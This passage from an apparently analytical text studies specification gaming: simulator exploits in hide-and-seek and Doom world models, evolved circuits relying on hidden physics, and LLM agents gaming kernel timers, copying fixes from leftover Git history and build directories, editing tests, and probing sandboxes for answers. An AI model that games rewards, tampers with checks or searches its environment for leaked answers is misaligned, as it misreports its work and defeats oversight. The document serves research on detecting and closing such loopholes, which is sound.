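Reinforcement learning, like evolution, can find such errors. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used it to train agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space containing fixed walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object so that only its own team can release it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. No reward depends directly on moving boxes or ramps.

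Six stages of strategy followed:

1. Hiders run away and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. After 10 million more, hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box from the ramp, and ride it to the shelter.
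6. Hiders lock every box before they build.

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts. They expected the fourth stage to be the last, and the riding, which they named box surfing, surprised them. It works because the agents' "move" action, which the designers had thought of as something like walking, applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that grips the box beneath it therefore carries the box along. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it along this way, since the forces between the two cancel out.

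Two other tricks did rely on errors in how the engine handled contact. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The trade site Packt Hub also reports that seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In early versions the space had no boundary, and *AI Finds A Way* describes hiders who grabbed a movable wall and ran backwards behind it for ever. The researchers stopped this by adding walls and a penalty for straying. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

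Someone trying to establish closure by testing could have watched the first 300 million games, seen no surfing, and concluded that the list of strategies was complete. Baker and colleagues suggest that this environment will probably not yield more than the six stages, and they may be right, but they earlier thought the same about four.

Rising scores can also hide the fact that a system has left the domain its designers assumed. *AI Finds A Way* describes researchers who trained agents to command small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but when they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area that the training software controlled. The game's built-in AI then took command and fought fairly well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

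### Training inside a learned model

Developers can also replace the hand-written simulator with a world model, in this case a neural network trained on recordings. This helps where nobody can write good equations, as with folding a T-shirt. But developers can then no longer find a wrong rule by reading the code.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way on a scene from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs that the player must dodge. They first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The agent was a controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned for survival without running the real game. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, and surviving for an average of more than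 750 steps counts as solving the task.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. No movement has these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the problem partly to the controller reaching situations unlike any in the recordings, where the predictions were poor. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

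Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. A setting called the temperature determines how widely the network's predictions vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
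| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Over the first four rows, controllers that score higher in the model score lower in the real game, and the two with nearly perfect scores in the model do no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Some of this gap arises without exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire whatever the player does, so the controller gets a high score without having to find a trick. At 1.30, the imagined game is so hard that the controller learns less. The best temperature lies in between and can't be identified from scores inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it because they could also test controllers in the real game.

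### Why an accurate model can still mislead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some disagreement of this kind is almost unavoidable. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its average in the model $T'$. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

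The theorem applies when the available policies include every small variation on at least one of them. The model is then exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as their real values, or all policies have the same value in either the model or reality.

The proof relies on small changes to a policy's action probabilities. At any policy, one direction of change raises the policy's value in the model fastest, and one raises its real value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change improves the policy in the model and worsens it in reality. If they coincide everywhere, the model and reality rank every pair of policies the same way. The result still holds when the comparison includes only policies close to the best, so ruling out bad policies doesn't solve the problem.

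The theorem sounds worse than it is, because the misranked policies may differ by a trivial amount, and nothing in it implies that training will find them. A second result limits the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any next event is never wrong by more than $\delta$. Suppose also that later rewards count for less, so that the agent in effect plans $N$ steps ahead. Call a misranking larger than $\varepsilon$ if the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that no misranking can be larger than

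$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta N(N-1)}{1+\delta(N-1)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $N = 10$, the worst misranking is about 0.09, out of a greatest possible total reward of 10. With $N = 100$, it is about 9 out of 100. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore makes the worst misranking about a hundred times larger, or ten times larger as a share of the total. A designer can limit how much a policy exploits the model's errors by keeping plans short, if the error is known everywhere. This condition is hard to meet, because developers usually measure a model's error on recordings, and a policy trained in the model may reach situations that no recording covers.

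### Robots in 2026

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested learned simulators for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The audit's rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training policies. The 10,000 rows of data contained no falls, so the networks had nothing from which to learn what falling is like. When policies trained inside simulators made of a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Under actual physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original project's policy.

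Researchers can repair a world model using recordings of its failures. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to pick up a box by its handle, using a world model built from 16.5 hours of video and movement data. People first explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for regions it predicted badly. Reinforcement learning then exposed more. In one simulated episode, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

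The team ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the results. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data. A policy trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 tries. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations lifted it in 7, so the advantage of training in the model is unproven on this task. Still, the further training removed the two tricks, and the method uses the errors that the search finds to correct the model. It depends on being able to try bad policies in reality without serious harm. A robot that grasps at empty air does no damage, but the same procedure would be hard to defend for a system whose failures are dangerous.

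Researchers now expect to deal with this problem. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of learning from a model and proposes using preferences to repair it. A survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), lists other countermeasures. One system starts its imagined episodes from selected recorded frames, so errors have less time to build up, and keeps updating the model along with the policy. Another filters imagined experiences before adding them to the training data. The survey recommends checking that the model's data support a situation before letting a policy learn from it, but adds that passing this check does not establish that the policy will do better in reality.

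Hand-written simulators also still contain errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined more than ten robot-control models in simulated tests and found that ejected objects were a frequent cause of failure. In one case, a robot had correctly put down a can when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew away, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot. The paper's auditing tool flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain, then replays the episode with one simulation setting changed. The error counted against the robot, so no search had selected for it. If the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, training would have rewarded reproducing the error.

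### Noise and what it leaves out

The oldest general remedy comes from Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in simulation in the 1990s. He recommended adding noise to every simulated feature that a controller should not rely on. If a feature varies randomly between trials, controllers that depend on it will perform inconsistently, and the search will favour those that ignore it. The simulator then needs to be accurate only about the features that matter for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting works on a similar principle.

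The amount of noise needed to stop a controller from learning a trick that exploits a simulator error depends on how much the trick scores. Suppose the trick scores 10 points in trials where the error is present and 0 in the others, while walking properly always scores 1. The trick still has the higher average score if the error is present in more than one trial in ten. This assumes that the controller cannot tell the trials apart. A controller with memory might test for the error at the start of a trial and use the trick only when it works.

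Domain randomisation, the modern descendant of Jakobi's method, draws new values for properties such as mass and friction in each training episode. Researchers hope the real world will fall within the range of simulated conditions the policy was trained in. *ReDex* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, varies the objects' dynamics, the controller's settings, and the noise in both observations and actions. It still adds a stage in which physical corrections to individual fingers provide data for a further policy, because surfaces differ and hardware wears out.

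This kind of randomisation varies the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. In the Euler spring, a designer could draw a new stiffness and mass for every episode, and the energy would still grow at every step, because the growth factor, $1 + (h\omega)^2$, is greater than 1 for every spring. Fast twitching would therefore be an advantage in every simulated world, though it is not one in reality. To remove the error, the designer has to know it exists and switch to a different integration method.

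Physics missing from a simulator causes the same difficulty. *PGDG* (2026) trained a two-armed robot to handle a cardboard box that its simulator treated as rigid. Real cardboard compresses and its edges become rounded, which reduces the grip and changes the direction of the contact forces. Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure in every real-world task. Training on physically varied data still helped because the policies learned to recover from slips, but varying the friction in a rigid-box simulation cannot reproduce the way cardboard deforms.

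*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested this limit. In simulation, the researchers gave a humanoid robot's joints a stiffness that the training simulator had left out. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation slowed to 0.00 metres per second. The researchers' method uses neural networks to disturb the joint torques during training, which can imitate forces that no listed parameter produces. A policy trained this way walked at 0.36 metres per second, still about 55% off the target. Broader disturbances therefore cover some physics that nobody has modelled, but designers still have to choose where to apply them, in this case at the joints.

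*ConCent* (2026) narrows the domain instead. It adjusts the contact shapes in the simulator until the object moves as it did in one real demonstration, then replays the demonstration there to extract the sequence of contacts. The policy learns to follow that sequence, so that training cannot exploit contacts that never happen in reality. The policy is therefore unlikely to find a better way of touching the object than the demonstrator's.

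Adding noise to a simulator prevents a system from relying on an unreliable feature only if a designer has identified that feature as unreliable. OpenAI's researchers could have randomised the friction of the floor and the weight of the boxes, and surfing would probably have survived, because nobody had considered that contact with the ground could vary. Training on real equipment avoids the simulator's errors, but circuits evolved on real chips depended on physical effects that their designers had also failed to consider.

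## Physical hardware used in ways the design left out

The transistors in a digital chip carry continuously varying voltages, which engineers must make behave like zeros and ones. Adrian Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, explains that a logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, so a slight change at the input swings the output almost all the way to one end of its range. During the swing, the output represents neither digit. Gordon and Bentley, in *Evolving Hardware*, describe how designers keep these intermediate voltages from causing errors. The manufacturer sets limits on timing and operating conditions, and a clock usually ensures that nothing reads a gate's output until the voltage has settled. If each gate needs 5 nanoseconds and a signal passes through 20 of them, the clock must leave at least 100 nanoseconds between ticks.

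Here the map $f$ turns voltages into digits. The closure equation holds because designers read the voltages only at the clock ticks and forbid circuits that would break it, such as a loop that feeds a gate's output back to its own input without waiting for the clock. These rules also make design possible for people. Thompson notes that someone designing without them would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit. A search that only measures what a circuit does doesn't need those equations, so if nobody imposes the rules on it, it can use any physical behavior of the silicon.

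### Side channels and covert channels

A *side channel* is a physical or software effect, such as timing, that carries information even though the design does not list it as a channel. The idea goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to another person's program on a shared computer and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode data in its bill, or alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while the owner watches how fast other programs run. Lampson called the second kind of route a *covert channel* because nobody intended it to carry information at all. Even at one bit per second, such a channel could leak a sixteen-digit card number in under a minute.

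Engineers now usually call a channel covert when the sender uses it deliberately, and a side channel when information escapes without anyone sending it. Lampson proposed that the operating system make the program's effect on each covert channel follow a pattern chosen by the customer, slowing the program down if necessary. This works only for channels that somebody has identified. A side channel is an outside effect for the system that leaks information and hidden state for a system that receives it.

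### Thompson's circuit

In the mid-1990s Thompson, at the University of Sussex, deliberately removed the rules of digital design. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can change by rewriting a memory on the chip. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours, and can compute any logical function of two inputs while passing other signals straight across. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed positions. A string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

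The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks until the wave changes, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat, about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

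The search was a genetic algorithm that began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage added up over each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, the score was proportional to

$$\Big|\,k_1\sum_{t\in 1\text{ kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in 10\text{ kHz}} i_t\,\Big|.$$

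A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm produced the other 49 from parents it selected by rank. Each of these had a 70% chance of combining two parents and received an average of 2.7 random bit changes.

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ correct for a flaw in the measuring equipment, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Without the correction, a circuit that copied its input to its output received a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, also failed, because small improvements did not raise the score.

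| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts |
| 220 | A copy of the input, plus an oscillation faster than the chip's logic can switch |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no stray spikes |

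Thompson ended the run after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. He writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The search was using the gates as amplifiers, at voltages that the digital description leaves out.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which eliminated about half the array. A program then froze cells at constant values and released any whose freezing made the circuit perform worse. Thompson counts 32 cells in the working circuit. Some cells that he could not freeze without harming performance had no connected path to the output. Freezing one in the top left corner caused occasional unwanted pulses or a slight delay. Freezing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit even though no other cell used its result, although two working signals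 did pass through it. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. At 31.2 °C, the output was steady at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, so both tones were well within the steady ranges. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output began to flicker for the higher tone at 43.0 °C and for the lower tone at 23.5 °C. The circuit had worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that occurred during evolution, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more of it.

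He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score there, so it did depend somewhat on the original region. But another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

### What the analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months working out how the circuit measured time. They found that a high input breaks all the feedback loops, and that within about 20 nanoseconds the gates settle at fixed values. They stay there for the rest of the pulse, which lasts 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher. When the pulse ends, the circuit oscillates briefly, and within 200 nanoseconds the output has the right value for the length of the pulse. Something must have recorded that length while no gate was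 switching. In the digital description, a long pulse and a short one leave the chip in the same state, yet different outputs follow, so there must be hidden state that the description omits.

Thompson and Layzell could explain the later steps. Most of the circuit amplifies a small difference in the first oscillations into a steady output, and this depends on exact delays in a few connections. The cells without a path to the output lie on or next to those connections and alter the delays. The origin of the small difference remained unknown, though Thompson and Layzell ruled out undetected pulses circulating in the loops and heat from the chip's own activity. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance,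 the unintended storage of charge in wires and components. Gordon and Bentley later wrote that parts of the mechanism were still not fully understood.

*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports a similar result on a modern FPGA rather than a discontinued one. The researchers evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, though its pulses were irregular and its rate later drifted by up to 100 per second. On two other chips of the same model it gave no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. When the researchers cooled the original chip to 7 °C, the output appeared only after several minutes, as the chip warmed up again.

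These circuits left the domain that the chip's manufacturer assumed, which Thompson had allowed and hoped for. The experiment shows that a search can come to depend on a physical effect that its designer cannot identify, even after months of looking. It doesn't show that ordinary software could find the same effects, because Thompson's search had the unusual ability to rewire every cell, while a program on a finished processor runs on gates that engineers have already arranged to obey the digital rules.

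### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit used physics inside the chip, and Layzell's experiments produced circuits that also used the room around them. Layzell built an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of computer-controlled switches that can connect components in any combination. He tried to produce a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but he supplied none.

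Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was noise. Part of the score depended on how close the frequency was to the target and how constant it stayed over 20 samples taken across 2 milliseconds. Frequencies up to 60 Hz earned nothing for this part, because he did not want a circuit to earn credit by picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity from its surroundings.

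Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. In other cases, circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated quickly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby desktop computers, which stayed regular enough for 2 milliseconds to earn high scores. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could affect the transistors. The circuits' output voltage also rose when somebody's hand came close, and it stayed up until the person left or touched something earthed.

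The score was also flawed because it rewarded amplified noise, so this was both a reward hack and an exit from the assumed domain. Other circuits did what Layzell wanted but relied on things he had not meant to include. In earlier experiments, some worked only while he was observing them with an oscilloscope, because it provided a path to 0 volts. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order.

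Layzell's circuits make Arbital's example of badly designed circuits that act as a radio more plausible, at least for reception. They received signals that ordinary computers emitted as a by-product. They did not send messages, and nothing in the experiment rewarded them for doing so. Anyone building a sealed room such as the one Cohen and colleagues propose has to consider every kind of signal that the equipment inside could emit or detect.

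Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how a simulated device can interact with its surroundings. The device therefore cannot acquire a sense that nobody wrote into the program. They compare the radio to an "ear" that Gordon Pask grew in 1958 from iron threads in a chemical solution, which learned to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. In their view, a new sensor needs a physical environment, parts without fixed functions, and parts that respond to many kinds of stimulus. The parts of a finished processor have fixed functions, which again limits what follows for ordinary software. But a simulated world still runs on a physical machine, and if a score depends on that machine's behaviour, such as its running time, the machine is part of the domain even if the programmer didn't model it.

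### Generated code that beats the timer

Such scores are common when AI systems write code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Faster code saves money, so developers reward speed. A GPU works separately from the computer's main processor, which sends it a routine called a *kernel* and then carries on without waiting for the result. Kernels wait in queues called *streams*. Kernels in the same stream run in order, but those in different streams can run at the same time.

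KernelBench, a public benchmark, contains 250 tasks, each with a reference program, and scores a replacement partly by how much faster it runs. Its timer measured the time between two markers in the GPU's main stream, one placed before the work and one after. If a replacement sent its work to a second stream, the GPU could reach the closing marker while that work was still running. For example, if a replacement moved all but half a millisecond of a 10-millisecond calculation to the second stream, the timer would report a twentyfold speed-up even though the answer arrived no sooner. Checking the answer might not expose this, because the calculation could have finished by the time the checker read it.

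Li, Sun and colleagues encountered this problem in *CUDA-L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster kernels. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used additional streams in this way, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. It is unclear from these figures whether the model was trying to mislead the timer. Programmers also use extra streams legitimately, to run independent calculations side by side. The model may have tried them for that reason, and training would then have reinforced them because they shortened the measured time.

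In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with an evolutionary search. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, but outside users soon found that one kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150-fold was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness test in a number of cases. A program can finish very quickly if it doesn't have to compute the right answer, so the flaw produced false speed-ups even though the clock was accurate.

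### Testing on varied hardware

To keep circuits from depending on one chip, Thompson proposed evolving them on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them. This resembles the noise that designers add to simulators, but the variation comes from real equipment, so it can include differences that nobody has listed.

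He and Layzell carried out a smaller version in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). According to the summary in Silva and Floriano's *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (2009), the task was again to distinguish the two tones, but the computer tested each candidate on four XC6216 chips under different conditions and counted only its worst result. This is stricter than taking an average, because a trick that fails on any of the chips scores zero. With an average, a trick that scores highly enough on one chip can still win, as it can in a noisy simulator.

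The final circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and cooling to −50 °C did not disturb it. Its one weakness was taking several cycles to respond when the tone changed. Thompson and Layzell had also made a 6 MHz clock available, but circuits did not have to use it. Gordon and Bentley report that the evolved circuit used the clock and that a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour. No rule had required digital design. A plausible explanation is that the manufacturer guarantees digital behaviour on every chip, so a circuit that relies on it is more likely to work on all of them.

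Testing evolved circuits on varied hardware removes only their dependence on conditions that differ between the tests. If Layzell had tested his oscillators on ten motherboards in the same laboratory, all ten could have received radio waves from the same computers. Thompson conceded that nobody could test every combination of conditions, and success on the tested ones may not carry over to the rest. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve circuits that multiply two- and three-bit numbers, using only some of the possible inputs as tests. Two three-bit numbers have 64 combinations, yet the search never found a circuit that was right for all of them, even with a fresh random selection of inputs in each generation. Later researchers suggested that partial tests work when different test cases reveal some of the same information, which they don't for multiplication.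 Tests on different chips of one model probably do reveal much of the same information, since the manufacturer works to make the chips alike.

### Better timing checks

Li, Sun and colleagues recommend countering the extra-stream trick directly by making the timer wait until every stream has finished. But their model found other ways to raise its score. Some programs stored a result and returned it when the same input came again, and some changed a task's settings to make it smaller. Testing with fresh inputs prevents the first trick, and checking the task's dimensions prevents the second. Sakana's later benchmark, robust-kbench (2025), tests kernels under more varied conditions than KernelBench does.

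A designer can also compare the reported time with the fastest time the hardware allows. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. A shorter reported time means that the measurement is wrong or that the program skipped some of the work, and the designer can tell this without knowing the trick. But this test can't detect a false time above that minimum. If a kernel that does all the work takes 10 milliseconds, a false report of 5 looks like an ordinary improvement.

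Generated code often runs in the same process as the timer, where it can replace the function that waits for the streams with one that returns immediately. A timer in a separate process is harder to tamper with, but its measurement includes the time needed to start the program and transfer its data, which can be far longer than the few microseconds that a small kernel takes.

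## Leftover files, scorers and host software in test environments

A generated kernel can tamper with a timer only if both run in the same process. A coding agent usually has full command-line access and can read most of the files on its machine. Developers train and test agents in the same kind of environment, so anything useful they leave on the machine can distort both the test scores and what the model learns.

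### The parts of a task

Many coding tasks come from the history of public software projects (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). A designer picks a bug report and the change that fixed the bug, then resets a copy of the project to its *base commit*, the saved state from before the fix. The bug report becomes the prompt. The project's files go into a *container*, a sandbox with its own file system that shares the host computer's operating system. When the agent finishes, the scorer runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The agent is not supposed to see these tests.

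Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained models on this kind of task and three others at once. For bug fixes, the agent has a command line, a file editor and a tool for submitting its work, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. For new features, the agent works from a written specification, and its code must pass tests of both the new feature and the project's existing behaviour. In the third kind of task, the agent sets up and repairs Linux systems. In the fourth, which resembles office work, it handles email, calendars and documents, and the scorer combines programmed checks with the judgement of another language model.

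A scorer can fail even when the agent stays within the domain its designers assumed. In the office tasks, the judging model was too lenient about malformed tool calls, and one run earned the full reward even though the software had rejected its calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office runs in the batch contained rejected calls. The agents had used only the intended tools, so the fault lay in the reward. After two milder repairs failed, Zhang and colleagues ended each run at its first malformed call and gave it no reward.

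### What designers leave in the container

Most software projects keep their history with a program called Git. Git stores each saved state as a *commit*, which points to a snapshot of all the files and to the commits before it. A branch is a named pointer to a commit. When a designer sets a project back to its base commit, the pointer moves, but the later commits stay in storage, including the one with the fix. Git deletes commits that no pointer leads to, but only during a clean-up, and by default it keeps recent ones.

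Designers also leave other things in or around the container without counting them as part of the task:

- *Build products*: building a Python project often copies its source code into a second directory. In a feature-writing task, that copy may still contain the code that the designer removed from the main directory.
- *Installed copies*: the target program may also exist in package archives and caches, because somebody once installed it on the machine.
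- *Editable tests*: if the scorer uses test files from the container, the agent can change the expected results or skip the tests that fail.
- *Configuration files*: CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the answer to a security task in a configuration file.
- *Host services*: software outside the container starts, stops and monitors it. If someone configures this software wrongly, the agent may be able to give it commands.

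In terms of the closure equation, leftover copies of the answer are hidden state. The designer treats containers with and without the fix in their history as the same task, but a command that prints the answer in one prints nothing in the other. Editable tests and host services add actions missing from the designer's model, because the agent can change something the designer assumed was fixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes rewriting tests and tampering with tools or logs as environment-level exploitation, which it distinguishes from, for example, padding an answer because the scorer favours long ones.

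### A fix copied from version history

One case that Zhang and colleagues describe involves Django, a framework for building websites. The task came from SWE-bench, a public collection of past bugs.

1. The container held Django as it was before the fix, but Git's storage still included the commit in which Django's own developers had fixed the bug.
2. The model ran `git show`, a command that prints a commit's message and the lines it changed.
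3. The model then modified the function that contained the bug.
4. Finally, it checked the result.

The designer had allowed all of these actions. Programmers use `git show` every day, and editing the function was the assignment. The scorer could not have detected the copying, because the designer had chosen tests that the original fix passes, and a copied fix leaves the same files as one the model worked out independently.

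In the second type of leak, the model was asked to write a feature and instead copied an implementation from the build directory, `build/lib`. In the third, the model found the missing code in a parallel source directory, then fixed the import errors caused by using code from another location.

In one early training run, models used leaked code in 12.33% of all feature-writing attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Attempts that used leaked code were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't.

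Zhang and colleagues removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build products, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so that changing them would not affect the score. These measures close the leaks people had already noticed. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue from the history of computer security that defenders who patch one attack at a time tend to fall behind, and that it can be better to build a different environment where the whole class of attacks is impossible. For coding tasks, this could mean starting with an empty container and adding only what the task needs, instead of copying a whole project and deleting whatever looks dangerous.

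### A hardened environment

Gui tested agents in an environment that came close to this. The container had no network connection and was read-only, so agents could inspect the code and propose a solution but not change anything. Gui rebuilt the Git history without later commits and deleted the leftover objects from storage. The machine had only a minimal set of Python packages and no other source code.

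The 20 tasks came from three large projects: ten from the Linux kernel, five from the video software ffmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solve on some attempts but not on others. Nine models attempted each task three times with the same tools and instructions, which makes 540 runs. Gui then searched the records of these runs for attempts to find the answer instead of working it out, and ranked them by how far they went beyond what an engineer could legitimately reach:

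| Severity | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Low | Looked for commits later than the base commit with ordinary Git commands, or tried to fetch the fix from the project's website |
| High | Read Git's raw storage to find commits that no pointer leads to |
| Critical | Searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox |

Gui accepted browsing the whole commit history with a routine command, even if this might reveal later commits. Gui also accepted fixes written from memory, since a model may have seen the current version of Linux in training.

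Every model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made attempts of the kinds in the table. Opus 4.8's only commands that matched a listed pattern were queries about installed packages in a task about a build failure, where Gui regards them as ordinary engineering. No model made such attempts in two of the tasks. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a file-type label to the description of an image format.

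DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went furthest in a task about a timing fault in Linux's networking code. It first searched the disk for another copy of the relevant file. It then reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at the base commit and that the fix might still be present, so it looked for later commits and unreferenced ones. When that failed, it tried to reach the Linux kernel's website, searched the package caches, and finally worked out its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash, working on a video decoder, recalled that ffmpeg's developers had already fixed the fault. It tried to download the current code, tried again to confirm that the network was down, and then derived the fix by analysis.

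Hardening removed the answers, so a correct solution in this environment had to come from reasoning or memory, but the agents still searched. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, the same searches would reach the home directory, other projects and stored passwords or keys. The container kept the agents harmless without changing what they looked for. A domain-based safety argument is meant to establish this kind of safety, but here it holds only for containers as restrictive as Gui's.

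The evidence has some weaknesses. Listing the installed header files could be part of honest work on a C program, and Gui's exemption for package queries shows how much the judgment of a command depends on the task. The results record whether a pattern appeared at least once in three runs, so they don't show how often a model behaved this way. Gui says the instructions assigned the role of a coding agent, encouraged the use of tools and set the read-only mode, but mentions no rule against looking for an existing fix. Gui believes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but these runs don't test that explanation.

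### Host software and a chess engine

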